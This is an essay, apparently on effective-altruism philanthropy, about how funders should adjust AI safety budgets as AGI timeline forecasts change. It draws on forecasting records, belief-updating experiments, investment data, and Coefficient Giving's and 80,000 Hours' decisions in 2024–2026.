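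The long programme has the opposite problem, because much of its work has to be done in sequence. If a research community could have grown by 20% a year, but its funding stopped in December 2022 and resumed in January 2026, it would be at most about 58% of the size it would otherwise have reached. Kokotajlo's forecasts came within a month of triggering that restart.

Under Lifland's 2021 forecast, the short programme's share would have been only $5 million a year, which may not have covered its fixed costs. If it didn't, the funder would have had to support someone else's programme or wait.

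Both rules also leave out leverage, other funders' spending, and the money and effort needed to change plans. Even a document is awkward to change. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Kokotajlo's median moved to 2028 while the team was writing, but they kept the scenario in 2027 because it was still his most likely year and because "it would be annoying to change". An organisation with staff and a lease has stronger reasons not to change its plans.

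### Most forecasters expected too little

Kokotajlo and Lifland are only two forecasters, and both have unusually short timelines. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, the writer Benjamin Todd (2026) compared a wider group's forecasts with 18 months of actual progress. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting geopolitical events, and the general public underestimated AI progress the most. AI experts did better but still underestimated it.

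| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of hard mathematics, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test, by the end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of task AI can complete 80% of the time, by the end of 2026 | Most forecasters: 3 hours | 3 hours by April 2026 |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic by the end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
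| AI solves a major open problem in mathematics | Median of over 1,000 AI researchers: about 2054 | September 2026 |

Todd's forecasts for both tests were higher than most of the panel's but still far too low. He gives two reasons. In early 2025, nobody could tell whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that, on the curve these scores tend to follow, going from 2% to 4% is as big a step as going from 10% to 20%.

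Some forecasts erred in the other direction. Todd may have been too optimistic about revenue, though he and most other forecasters were right to expect little effect on GDP or employment so far. He found that the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic, and that what they expected in six months tended to take six to eighteen. The AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), which tracks the most prominent public predictions, had settled five by September. Four were wrong because the dates they gave were too early, including predictions that AI would write 90% of code by 2025 and make radiologists obsolete by 2021.

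The *AI 2027* scenario was also too fast. In February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. By August, the group's estimate was 70–90%. The scenario ran faster than their median forecasts, so they should have expected some shortfall.

Todd's questions are also less independent than they look, because they cover the same 18 months and a single surprise, the persistence of the faster trend, explains many of the misses. They are mostly about test scores and revenue, but a funder choosing policy work also needs political and cultural predictions. In *Forecasting alpha is running out*, Nardo (2026) points out that predictions of that kind in Kokotajlo's 2021 essay about the future mostly didn't hold up, while the technical ones did.

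### Should a funder move once and stay there?

A good forecaster shouldn't be able to predict the direction of their next revision. If Lifland expected to raise his probability next month, he should raise it today. His median moved earlier five times in a row between 2021 and April 2025, which suggests he was reacting too slowly. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) says he thinks many people who revised their forecasts after METR's report were correcting an earlier failure to update, and should have made much of the change months before.

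If a funder's source errs in a predictable direction, the funder should correct for it all at once. This favours one larger, lasting move over a series of small ones, but it doesn't usually justify a complete switch. *AGI 2027 예측은 채점될까* (Lee, 2026), a post comparing AGI forecasts, reports a median of 2050 from LEAP, a panel of experts and superforecasters surveyed in April and May 2026. The panel defined AGI as AI that outperforms top-10% experts on 90% of non-physical tasks at no more than five times the human cost. With that median, the short programme would get about 10% of the money on the lognormal curve. If the funder decides from Todd's results that the panel's forecast wait for AGI is twice as long as it should be, the share rises to 24%. The switching rule wouldn't move any money unless the forecast wait were too long by a factor of almost five.

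The same correction would make no sense for Kokotajlo, whose published scenario predicted faster progress than occurred. A streak of revisions in one direction can also end. A funder that noticed Lifland's five moves in April 2025 and expected a sixth would have seen his median slip by four years over the next seven months. Some revisions are noise, and following them costs money. In the comments under the April 2026 update by Kokotajlo and colleagues, another forecaster withdrew a comparison with their medians after looking at his own numbers more carefully, and admitted that his views weren't very stable.

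One compromise is to use proportional shares but move the budget only when it is at least 20 percentage points from its target. On Kokotajlo's record since November 2020, this funder would have moved twice, from 30% to 53% in December 2022 and then to between 79% and 94% in November 2026. It would have avoided the reversal of 2025, when a funder following the proportional rule would have taken $21 million out of the short programme and later put it back. At the worst point, in January 2025, its split was equivalent to losing about 7% of that year's budget under log value. A 10-point band would have kept that loss to about 2% but required four moves, one of them later reversed. Cook's finding that small changes of mind are worth little also supports using some band, though a width chosen after seeing the record will look good on it.

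The advantage of making no change in 2025 also depends on the November forecasts being roughly right. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, argues that METR's evidence is about AI automating AI research. He says it should not change the minds of people who expected progress to stall between that and TED-AI, perhaps for lack of data in other fields. He also doubts that AI caused most of the acceleration. Anthropic probably gave its researchers more computing power for experiments as they became more productive, which could explain about as much of the speed-up as AI's help. In a survey at OpenAI, the typical researcher would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the newest AI instead of an older model. He calculates from this that AI makes researchers about 1.3 times as fast, well below the sevenfold figure in his earlier analysis.

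His first objection seems stronger to me, because the funder's short programme depends on TED-AI and the best new measurements are of something else. If Kokotajlo's TED-AI median went back to mid-2029, the chance of TED-AI within five years would be about 70%, and the proportional rule would move between $9 million and $24 million back out of the short programme. The switching rule would leave everything there until the median moved past late 2031. That saves the cost of moving, but it leaves no money for the possibility that TED-AI takes longer than five years, which has a 6% to 21% chance on the November numbers.

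## How people and companies adjust in experiments and investment data

Under the proportional rule, a funder changes its budget every time its forecast changes. People may not do this naturally, even when nothing stops them. Psychologists and economists have studied this with a laboratory task in which people can change their answers with almost no effort. Data on company investment show what happens when changing course is expensive.

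### Tracking a hidden probability with a slider

In the task, a computer draws a ring from a box of red and blue rings, shows it and puts it back. The participant moves a slider to estimate the percentage of blue rings in the box, then clicks a button to see the next ring. The true percentage changes during the session. Each ring gives a little evidence of the current percentage, so an ideal observer, who used all the evidence correctly, would move the slider slightly after almost every draw.

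People usually don't adjust their estimates after every new observation. In *The Perception of Probability* (2014), Gallistel and colleagues asked participants to estimate a probability from a series of draws, using a slider. All of them left the slider alone for many draws and then moved it, sometimes a long way and sometimes only slightly. *Discrete Adjustment to a Changing Environment* (Khaw, Stevens and Woodford, 2017) used the task to study behaviour that might also explain how companies set prices. Its participants also moved the slider in jumps, and their answers were partly random, even after accounting for everything they had seen. They also preferred round numbers, even when these took more effort to select.

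In both experiments the hidden percentage stayed constant for a while and then jumped, so participants may have changed their estimates in steps only because the percentage did. Ricci and Gallistel (2017), in *Accurate step-hold tracking of smoothly varying periodic and aperiodic probability*, avoided this problem by making the percentage change smoothly. In one version it rose and fell in a wave that repeated every 200 draws. Participants still moved in steps, changing their estimate about once every 12 draws, and were wrong by 16 percentage points on average. However, only four people took part in that version.

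None of these participants pivoted in the sense of moving everything at once, as a funder might. Someone who leaves the slider at 40% for a dozen draws and then moves it to 55% has adjusted late, but still gives substantial weight to both colours, much as a funder would if it ignored a year of forecasts and then moved 15% of its budget. The experiments therefore provide evidence about how often people adjust, but no support for moving everything at once.

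### What happens when the slider is easier to move

Forsgren, Juslin and van den Berg (2024), in *Further perceptions of probability*, doubted that the steps were as universal as earlier researchers thought, after a pilot with 60 people showed little sign of them. Their next experiment copied Ricci and Gallistel's wave with 30 participants, mostly students, who each saw 2,000 draws. Many moved in steps, but some didn't, and the group was much less accurate than Ricci and Gallistel's four participants.

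Forsgren and colleagues then noticed two details of the earlier designs. Researchers had told participants that the contents of the box could change, and had made the slider slightly awkward to use. Participants could keep an estimate just by clicking a button already under the cursor, but to change it they had to move the cursor to the slider, drag it and go back to the button.

A second experiment varied both details with 60 new participants, who earned more for greater accuracy. Half learned that the box might change after each draw. Half used the awkward slider, and the rest used one that followed the mouse.

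| Participants | Average wait between changes | Average error |
|---|---|---|
| Told of changes, awkward slider | 10.1 draws | 16 points |
| Told of changes, easy slider | 5.0 draws | 26 points |
| Not told, awkward slider | 39.6 draws | 31 points |
| Not told, easy slider | 7.9 draws | 28 points |

Saving a second or so of effort halved the wait for people who knew about the changes and cut it by four fifths for those who didn't. The four-fifths figure exaggerates the effect on a typical person because two participants in the third row waited 126 and 195 draws on average. If the four groups were equally large, the average without those two would be about 21 draws, still well above 7.9.

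Only the group in the first row reproduced the earlier combination of long waits and accurate estimates. The group in the second row adjusted twice as often but was less accurate, so frequent adjustment doesn't guarantee good tracking. Each group had only about 15 people, and the easier slider had no clear effect on accuracy overall. Knowing that the box could change had a more reliable effect, reducing the average error from 30 points to 21.

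Even the best group's accuracy is hard to judge. If the percentage swung between 0 and 100, someone who left the slider at 50% for the whole session would be wrong by about 32 points on average. The people who didn't know about the changes would then have gained very little from 2,000 rings.

### Why people wait and then move

Khaw and colleagues' results count against the simple version of the threshold, or "Ss", model that economists often use to explain jumps. In that model, each adjustment has a fixed cost, so a person waits until the error is large enough to be worth correcting. Someone who moves the slider only when it is 10 points off should never move it by 2 points, but participants made many adjustments of both sizes.

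Limited attention fits their results better. A participant may mostly click without thinking and only occasionally ask whether the estimate is still right. The right estimate will sometimes have changed a lot since the last check and sometimes hardly at all, so the moves will vary in size. Occasional checking would also explain why the timing of the moves looks random. A foundation that reviews its strategy once a year would likewise make large changes in some years and small ones in others.

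Gallistel and colleagues favored the explanation that people test a belief before replacing it. Suppose a participant thinks half the rings are blue, and will give up that belief only if it implies less than a 5% chance of drawing at least as many blue rings as they just saw. Eight blue rings in ten aren't enough, because eight or more would occur 5.5% of the time, but nine are, because nine or more would occur only 1.1% of the time. The slider therefore stays at 50% through a run of fairly suggestive evidence and then moves because of a single ring.

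A funder that tests each new forecast separately in this way could find each one too weak to act on, and so fail to respond to a long run of small changes.

Forsgren and colleagues think both kinds of process may be involved. In their account, people revise a private estimate from moment to moment, hold broader beliefs about how the box behaves, and move the slider only when the correction is worth the effort. Britt Lab's *Is Intermittent Updating of Probability Estimates Due to Motor Costs?* (2024) describes this last behavior as a reasonable way to save work by tolerating a little imprecision, especially for undergraduates who take part for course credit and want to finish quickly. But saving effort can't be the whole explanation, because Khaw's participants made extra effort to choose round numbers.

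Participants may also have taken the awkward slider as a hint that the experimenter didn't expect them to change their estimates often. Forsgren and colleagues tentatively suggest this to explain why information and effort had such different effects in combination. A grantmaker whose employer requires a board meeting for every budget change could easily infer that the employer doesn't expect frequent changes.

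A forecaster's private estimate can also differ from the one they last reported. Kokotajlo's published median moved in steps, much like a participant's slider, partly because a median given as a year can't show a change of two months. A funder that needs a current probability should therefore ask the forecaster for one, since the last published number may be long out of date.

Waiting accounted for only a modest part of participants' errors. In Forsgren and colleagues' second experiment, making too few adjustments explained 13–14% of the error with the awkward slider and 5–6% with the easy one. Another 13–20% came from estimates that lagged behind the hidden percentage. The rest, more than 70% in every group, had other causes, such as moving the slider to the wrong place.

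Waiting does more harm when the world changes faster. In the first experiment, adjusting too rarely caused 12% of the error when the wave took 500 draws to repeat, but 33% when it took 200. A funder's review schedule that worked when median timelines moved by a year or two at a time could therefore be too slow for a year like 2026.

### Bursts of investment in factories

A factory owner who expects more demand can buy a few machines every year or wait and build a new production line. In *Capital Adjustment Patterns in Manufacturing Plants*, Doms and Dunne (1998) used records from more than 13,700 American plants in over 300 industries to study which approach manufacturers take. Many plants invested in large bursts, and the largest bursts accounted for a large share of their total investment. But plants varied so much that no single pattern describes a typical factory. A 1994 version of the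 paper reached the same conclusions with over 33,000 plants.

Russell Cooper, John Haltiwanger and Laura Power found that a plant becomes more likely to have a burst of investment the longer it has gone without one. A fixed cost would produce this pattern, because old equipment and unmet demand build up until replacing everything is worth the disruption. If managers checked at random moments whether to invest, the chance of a burst would depend much less on the time since the last one.

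A more recent study, *Asymmetric Investment Rates* (Bai, Li and colleagues, 2024), measured investment by whole companies, using all those in Compustat, a database of corporate accounts. In about a third of the yearly observations, a company invested more than 20% of its existing capital, which the economists count as a spike. The typical company made 39% of its total investment in the 20% of years when it invested most, so it invested about two and a half times as much in those years, on average, as in the others.

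This is weaker evidence of jumps than it appears, because steady growth can produce similar figures. A company that increased its investment smoothly by 10% a year for 20 years would make 37% of the total in its last four years. A company that replaces 10% of its equipment and expands by another 12% every year would exceed the 20% threshold for a spike each time. The company figures are consistent with lumpy investment, but the plant records are better evidence because they show bursts where they happen. Companies with several plants can also smooth their totals by upgrading one plant at a time.

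Bai and colleagues found that companies had positive investment in 92% of cases and negative investment, meaning that they reduced their capital, in fewer than 6%. Companies usually seem to invest regularly and occasionally make large additions. A funder could copy this by keeping every programme open, making small changes at its annual review, and saving large changes for new organisations or major expansions.

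### When individual jumps produce a smooth total

Total investment can change gradually even if every factory invests in bursts, because the bursts come at different times. Suppose each factory has a one in five chance of a big investment year, independent of the others. Among 10,000 factories, about 2,000 will have one in any given year, and that number will typically vary by only 40, or 2%. Among ten factories, the average will be two, but the number will typically vary by 1.3, or more than 60%.

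Real plants don't invest independently of each other. Doms and Dunne found that the number of plants having their largest burst of investment rose and fell closely with total investment. In good years, more managers decide to stop waiting and invest. If the chance of a big year is 25% in a boom and 15% in a slump, the number of plants having one, out of 10,000, swings between 2,500 and 1,500, and adding more plants doesn't make the swings proportionally smaller. Total investment is therefore smoother than any one plant's, but it still moves when something affects many plants together.

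Specialised funders can smooth a field's total spending in the same way, but AI safety has few large ones. If one funder supplies 70% of the money, 30 others supply 1% each, and they all change strategy at unrelated times, the field's spending will vary about as much as if it had only two equal funders. This is because the smaller donors can do little to smooth out a change by the largest one.

People in the field are also likely to adjust at around the same time. METR's report in November 2026 reached all of them at about once, much as a boom reaches every manufacturer. A large funder therefore has more reason than a factory owner to spread out its own changes, because it can't count on others to move at a different time or in a different direction.

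### How far the comparison with funders goes

The laboratory task gives people far more practice than any funder will get. Participants saw a new ring every second or two, whereas a funder relying on quarterly forecasts would need 500 years to receive 2,000 of them. A forecast contains much more information than a ring, but it combines evidence with someone else's judgement. Transformative AI arrives only once, so a funder can't learn from repeated outcomes whether it has been adjusting too slowly.

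The funder also has much more at stake, and changing course is much harder for it, so it could adjust either faster or more slowly than the people in the experiments. Foundation staff presumably care more about their decisions than students who want to finish an experiment, so they should pay closer attention. But if a slightly awkward slider can double the wait between changes, then redundancies, new contracts and a vote by trustees may delay a change for a very long time. The experiments also tested people working alone, so they can't show whether a small group of trustees would adjust more smoothly than one person or would need even stronger evidence before changing course.

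Investment data are limited in a different way, because they mostly show companies expanding. A company with too many machines can cut back by not replacing the ones that wear out. The funder that moves $20 million into its short-timelines programme has to take the money from people already doing other work, and company records contain few comparable cuts.

Growth makes this easier for funders too. If the example funder's annual budget rises from $100 million to $150 million, it can reach its new 50/30/20 split without cutting any programme, by adding $45 million to the short programme and $5 million to the medium one.

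## What a large funder did between 2024 and 2026

Coefficient Giving grew in this way between 2024 and 2026. Its yearly commitments to AI safety rose about sixfold, and nearly all its other funds got bigger budgets too. Most of the money comes from Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Coefficient Giving has publicly explained many of these decisions, and AI timelines were often not the main reason.

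### AI grants rose from $168 million to over $1 billion

| Commitments | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical AI safety, security and field-building | $168 million | $351 million | On track for over $1 billion |
| Biosecurity | $30 million | $65 million | Over $150 million by September |
| Grants that GiveWell recommends | About $100 million | About $100 million | $1 billion |

The first two GiveWell figures are equal annual shares of a three-year, $300 million commitment. In August 2026, Coefficient Giving committed $352 million to the AI work in the first row, slightly more than in all of 2025.

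According to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), grants from its technical AI safety team rose from $46 million to $157 million in 2025, accounting for about 60% of that year's increase in AI commitments. The chief executive, Alexander Berger, explained that more capable AI had made experimental safety research more tractable. The field now had useful research to do and was short of money and people. This change in leverage would have justified more spending even if timelines had stayed the same.

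In March 2026, Berger warned that AI giving might not increase dramatically that year. His grantmakers could spend their limited time on bigger grants to existing groups or on helping to found new ones that could use far more money in 2027 and 2028, and he preferred the second if the two conflicted. Six months later, AI giving for the year was on track to nearly triple, which he hadn't expected.

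Faster procedures made some of this possible. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it, and Coefficient Giving approved one $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. It also made larger grants, and most of the grants above $20 million that it has ever made for global catastrophic risks date from 2026. Staff time is still the main limit on what it can do.

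### The reasons it gave

In a post, the head of the AI and biosecurity programme gave shorter timelines as the first reason for urgency. Many experts now thought transformative AI might arrive within a few years. The programme head had also come to expect it sooner, because of rapid technical progress, coding agents, AI companies' revenue growth and personal experience of using AI. But the programme head also wrote that most of the programme's work is worth doing even if timelines are long.

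The second reason was the prospect of new donors. Stan's *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (2026) reports that Berger expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI list their shares, an amount Berger compared to four or five Gates Foundations. Charities need time to hire and plan, so Coefficient Giving thinks a dollar they receive now is worth more than one they receive in two years.

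Its leaders' beliefs seem to have changed gradually while its budget moved in large steps, much like the slider in the laboratory experiments. Berger wrote that he had started each of the last few years half expecting AI progress to slow down, and that people with short timelines had predicted it much better than he had. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna says she came to see AI as urgent by watching the evidence build up and trusting the colleagues closest to it, rather than through any single argument.

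Coefficient Giving also added a team for short timelines without reorganising its thematic teams. Claire Zabel started it in 2025 so that the funder could respond faster if timelines turned out to be short. In March 2026 she was still hiring and deciding which projects to prioritise.

None of these posts gives the new team's budget, so an outsider can't calculate how Coefficient Giving divides its money among short, medium and long timelines. The division may not matter much if most of the work is useful on any timeline.

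### A bigger jump in global health

In December 2025, Coefficient Giving set aside a little over 10% of its planned 2026 giving for GiveWell's recommendations (*Allocating $175M to GiveWell’s Recommendations for 2026*, 2025). Seven months later, it raised the amount almost sixfold (*Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion*, 2026). The money pays for vaccinations, vitamin supplements and similar programmes, none of which has to be finished before transformative AI arrives.

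Coefficient Giving's main reason was that it expected more money later, from both Good Ventures and other donors. AI progress was a "secondary factor", and the third reason was that Good Ventures had long wanted to give faster.

AI timelines matter to a health budget because transformative AI, if it goes well, could make the world much richer. Poor countries would then need less aid, so a funder with a fixed sum for global health should spend it sooner. Shorter timelines therefore raise this year's spending on both AI safety and malaria, without necessarily moving money from one to the other.

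AI's share of the total seems to have changed little. The $351 million was about 35% of the roughly $1 billion Coefficient Giving directed in 2025. If giving outside the table's three rows had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share in 2026 would be about 38%. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) describes rapid growth in the other health programmes too, which would make the share smaller. These figures are rough because some commitments cover several years and AI policy grants may not be in the first row. But they suggest that AI timelines had much more effect on how fast Coefficient Giving spends than on how it divides its money between causes.

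### The smoothing argument

Coefficient Giving's models suggest that global health funders do the most good when total funding stays fairly even over time. If money is scarce one year and plentiful the next, excellent projects go unfunded in the first year and weaker ones get money in the second. A donor who can give now should therefore give more before other donors arrive.

Suppose a funder has $1.2 billion for the next two years, other donors are giving $400 million this year, and the value of each year's giving is logarithmic in that year's total. If the others will give $400 million again next year, the funder should give $600 million in each year. If it learns that they will give $1.2 billion next year, it should give $1 billion now and $200 million later, so that the total is $1.4 billion in both years. Its spending this year rises by two thirds, even though AI timelines haven't changed.

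The new money may never come. Coefficient Giving says it doesn't know what some very volatile assets will be worth, how much of that value will go to philanthropy soon, or how much of that philanthropy will support global health. It thinks future funding is as likely to be much larger than expected as it is to be low or zero.

If the other donors are equally likely to give $2 billion or $400 million next year, the average is still $1.2 billion. But with log value, the funder should give only $800 million now, because a dollar saved for next year does far more good if the others give little.

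Even so, giving too much early does less harm in this example than giving too little. If the new money doesn't arrive, having given $800 million instead of $600 million is equivalent to losing about 2% of all the donors' spending over the two years. If the $2 billion does arrive, having given only $600 million is equivalent to losing about 10%. If the new money doesn't arrive and a crash also halves whatever the funder has kept, giving $800 million is slightly better, because money already spent can't lose its value.

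The example leaves out the harm to charities that expand and then have to shrink. In 2021, GiveWell aimed to direct $1 billion in 2025, but it later lowered its forecast because it expected less funding from Coefficient Giving. GiveWell granted $418 million in 2025, according to its *Scaling Our Impact, with Support from a $1 Billion Commitment* (2026).

### Cutting the funding bar in half

To spend more, Coefficient Giving lowered its global health funding bar from about 2,000x to about 1,000x. At 1,000x, each dollar has to do as much good as giving $1,000 to someone who earns $50,000 a year. This is equivalent to saving a year of healthy life for every $100, compared with every $50 at the old bar.

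The bar had been near 1,000x in 2022–23 and rose to about 2,100x in 2023, partly because Good Ventures' assets had fallen. It has since halved, so a charity that only just qualified in 2022 could have lost its funding in 2023 and qualified again in 2026 without changing its work.

GiveWell got such a large increase partly because Coefficient Giving thinks returns diminish more slowly for GiveWell's grants than for its own. In the constant-eta formula, halving the bar justifies multiplying spending by 2^(1/eta). Spending would double if eta were 1 and grow about sixfold if eta were 0.375, Coefficient Giving's 2021 figure for GiveWell. The actual funding grew 5.7-fold, from $175 million to $1 billion.

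The match is probably partly luck, since the curve should apply to all of GiveWell's money, not just one donor's. GiveWell also lowered its own threshold in 2026, from 8 to 6 times its benchmark, but it estimates that this may add only around $90 million of grants this year. It attributes its growth to several other things, including larger grants and a research team that grew from 38 people to 79.

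Coefficient Giving's bar is still lower than GiveWell's. By Coefficient Giving's conversion, its 1,000x bar is about 4.5 times GiveWell's benchmark, so GiveWell's weakest grants would do about a third more good per dollar than Coefficient Giving's weakest health grants. That is a reason to move still more money to GiveWell or to raise the 1,000x bar.

In July, Coefficient Giving called the increase a "one-off surge". Four months later, in *$3.5 Billion in Additional Commitments to GiveWell's Recommendations for 2027–2028*, Reid (2026) announced $1.5 billion for GiveWell's core grants in 2027 and another $2 billion for malaria over two years. Reid said the main reason was Moskovitz and Tuna's wish to give faster, which had been the third reason given in July. He repeated the smoothing argument but didn't list AI timelines as a reason.

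Coefficient Giving raised its commitment in a single day, but the charities are getting the money over a longer period. By the end of November 2026, it had paid for 30 GiveWell-recommended grants that year, worth about $373 million, out of the $1 billion it had promised.

### Objections from other donors

Some donors thought the extra money would do more good over the next decade in fields such as AI safety and biosecurity. Others replied that Good Ventures was increasing its budgets in every area, so giving more to GiveWell didn't mean cutting another programme. That only partly answers the objection, because money spent on bed nets this year can't pay for AI safety in 2028. A better answer is that the AI programme is limited by its grantmakers' time and would have struggled to spend another $825 million well in 2026. GiveWell does most of the work of choosing its grants, so Coefficient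 Giving can send it large sums with few extra staff.

Smaller donors worried that if a very large funder paid for the best projects, their next dollar to GiveWell would do less good. Coefficient Giving accepts this and thinks it reasonable for some donors to go elsewhere, but warns them not to overreact. GiveWell has promised to tell donors if it grows so large that it thinks they have more effective options. Lowering its threshold from 8 to 6 means a marginal dollar does up to 25% less good, which matters to someone choosing between two similar charities but doesn't make GiveWell a poor choice.

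The concentration of money in a few hands is harder to fix. Coefficient Giving says it wants the field to depend less on any single funder, including itself. Its Launchpad Funds programme offers from $200,000 to more than $50 million to start or expand specialised health funds. Each fund will have one manager responsible for solving a problem and, eventually, other donors. However, new funds don't spread the risk if their donors all became rich from the same companies. Stan makes a similar point about AI safety, arguing that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on what those companies are worth.

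Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks how likely the leading AI companies are to lose something like 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One person he consulted thought the chance was "not that low" and reported that Claude had put it at 10%. Another suggested that a crash might not matter much, because funding would be worth much less then. That may be true of AI safety, if a crash means that AI is progressing slowly. In that case, wealth in AI shares works like a mission hedge, even if nobody planned it. But the argument doesn't apply to GiveWell's work, because children will need bed nets just as much after a crash.

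### Which changes were gradual

Coefficient Giving kept its thematic AI teams, funded work that is useful across many possible AI timelines, and expanded its health work, rather than switching to a short-timelines strategy. The closest it came to shifting resources was adding Zabel's team, though outsiders can't measure how much money shifted as a result.

Many of the individual decisions were jumps. The GiveWell commitment and the funding bar each changed in one step. The $352 million in August was 12 times the monthly average for 2025, a burst like those Doms and Dunne found in factories. Large grants explain some of this unevenness, since a new organisation can't be founded in part. Coefficient Giving recently approved $160 million for a single new alignment organisation, and it is looking for more founders through *Project Tailwind*, a call for ambitious AI safety initiatives.

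It is much harder to say how large the response to timelines was, because wealth, the donors' preferences and timelines all changed together. Anthropic was worth $380 billion in February 2026, according to Fortune (2026), and $965 billion by the end of May. Its annualised revenue had grown from $10 billion to over $47 billion in about five months. The head of the AI programme treats revenue growth at AI companies as evidence for shorter timelines. That growth also makes future donors richer, so Coefficient Giving's two main reasons rest partly on the same numbers.

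Governments were also cutting foreign aid. GiveWell directed about $50 million of its grants in the first half of 2026 to urgent gaps left by these cuts. Coefficient Giving's July announcement doesn't list the cuts as a reason, but they gave donors more good projects to fund.

The best available test is late 2022, when wealth and timelines should have pushed the global health funding bar in opposite directions. Technology shares were down, ChatGPT had just come out, and Kokotajlo's median dropped to 2027 around then. If timelines had been the main influence on the global health budget, the bar should have fallen, but it roughly doubled in 2023. This is only one case, and Coefficient Giving gave other reasons for the rise, including better opportunities. But it fits the July announcement, in which expected money mattered more than timelines.

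But total giving didn't fall with the donors' assets. Berger (March 2024) reported in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* that annual giving had nearly doubled in two years, to over $750 million. A funder can therefore raise the bar in one programme while spending more overall.

### Spending rates and other large donors

Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, wrote that Good Ventures was close to the level of spending needed for its founders to give everything away in their lifetimes. If that means another 40 years and investments earn 5% a year, a donor can give away about 5.8% of the starting sum each year, compared with about 23% if the donor wants to finish in five years.

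Good Ventures' spending in 2025 was far below the five-year rate. It gave about $800 million through Coefficient Giving, not counting roughly $200 million from other donors. Fortune's *Meet the millennial Meta cofounder and ex-journalist wife* (2025) puts the couple's fortune at $20 billion in its headline and Moskovitz's at $10 billion in the text, which gives a spending rate of 4% or 8%.

The rate for 2026 is even less certain. The commitments in the table's three rows total at least $2.15 billion, which is 11% of a $20 billion fortune but only about 5% if the fortune has since doubled. A very large increase in grants can therefore leave the spending rate almost unchanged.

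Other large donors have set their plans in quite different ways.

In May 2025 Bill Gates announced that the Gates Foundation would spend $200 billion over twenty years and close at the end of 2045. He attributed the date to the urgency of the problems the foundation works on and didn't base it on a forecast of transformative AI. Berger's comparison implies that the foundation spends $8 billion to $10 billion a year, which is about 5% of the roughly $185 billion that it and Gates together had when he announced the plan.

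**The OpenAI Foundation** has a purpose related to AI, but when it announced its initial commitment, it set no deadline for spending the money and didn't tie it to any AI timeline. The foundation is OpenAI's nonprofit parent, and it kept about 26% of the company, then worth around $130 billion, when OpenAI restructured in October 2025. It initially committed $25 billion to health and to "AI resilience", which includes protecting people from AI's risks. Spending that over ten years would use about 2% of the stake a year, and spending it over two years would use about 10% a year.

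**Jaan Tallinn**, a co-founder of Skype and an early investor in Anthropic, promised to fund grants each year from 2020 to 2024 worth at least 20,000 times that year's lowest price of ether, a cryptocurrency. In 2024 the minimum was $42 million, and he reported $51 million of grants. AI risk is his main cause, but the minimum depended on the price of ether, so AI timelines could affect only what he gave above it. Outsiders have no reliable figure for his wealth, so they cannot calculate his spending rate.

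The next group of donors may be larger than any of these. Olson (2026), in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy*, expects the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI to create the world's largest charitable organisations. KQED reported in *Anthropic’s Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall* that Anthropic has pledged 5% of its shares and that its seven co-founders say they will give away 80% of their equity. At Anthropic's value in May, the company's 5% pledge would be worth about $48 billion.

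*With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. Coefficient Giving announced its $3.5 billion for GiveWell eleven days later. Reid doesn't connect the two events, but the listing brought some of the donors he expected closer to having money to give.

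## Organisations that changed strategy all at once

Some organisations have announced a new direction in a single post, whereas Coefficient Giving kept its existing AI teams and gave them more money. The best-known announcements include those by 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation; the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research nonprofit in Berkeley; and OpenAI, which gave a new team four years to solve one problem.

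### 80,000 Hours narrows its focus to AGI

80,000 Hours had ranked AI risk as the world's most pressing problem since 2016, but it also covered nuclear war, pandemics, factory farming and global health. On 20 March 2025 it announced that its new work would focus on helping people make the arrival of AGI go well. Bowerman (2025) wrote in *80,000 Hours is shifting its strategic approach to focus more on AGI* that AGI by 2030 was plausible, which most of the staff would not have predicted five years earlier. He added that people had a chance to influence laws and norms for AI because these were still unsettled. He called the change a bet that might not pay off.

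The change affected some programmes much more than others, according to the staff's comments under the announcement and a later review.

| Programme | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New articles | Many different problems | As a rule, only topics that bear on AGI |
| Podcast | 12 of 38 episodes in 2024 about AI | Plan for about 80% of episodes to be about AI |
| Job board | About 5,000 roles a year in many fields | Still many fields, with a higher bar for roles outside AI |
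| Career advice calls | Already favoured people interested in AI risk | Also seeks out people who could contribute to AI safety soon |
| Old articles and interviews | Online | Still online, but less prominent |

Bowerman's reason for the difference between the job board and the articles was that adding a global health job to the board hardly slows the search for AI jobs, but a writer who spends weeks on an article about global health can't spend them on one about AI. 80,000 Hours' *Half-year update* (2026) reports that the web team had six people around the start of 2026, so each article took up a large part of what the writers could do in a year.

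80,000 Hours also cut back on time-consuming work for its job board. In the comments, 80,000 Hours (2025) said it would keep listing health and animal welfare jobs at organisations that evaluators such as GiveWell had already identified, but would spend less time looking for new roles in those fields and judging borderline ones.

The podcast kept about a fifth of its episodes for other subjects. The web team could have done the same with its articles, though with greater drawbacks. The team had a reasonable case for not doing so, because it already had years of articles on other problems online and too few on AI. Even if returns to writing diminish quickly, the next article on AI may do more good than another on nuclear war.

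A website's front page is harder to divide among problems. Staff at 80,000 Hours worried that visitors were leaving without learning how urgent the organisation thought AI was. The page can't convey that urgency while presenting AI as one of many problems of similar importance.

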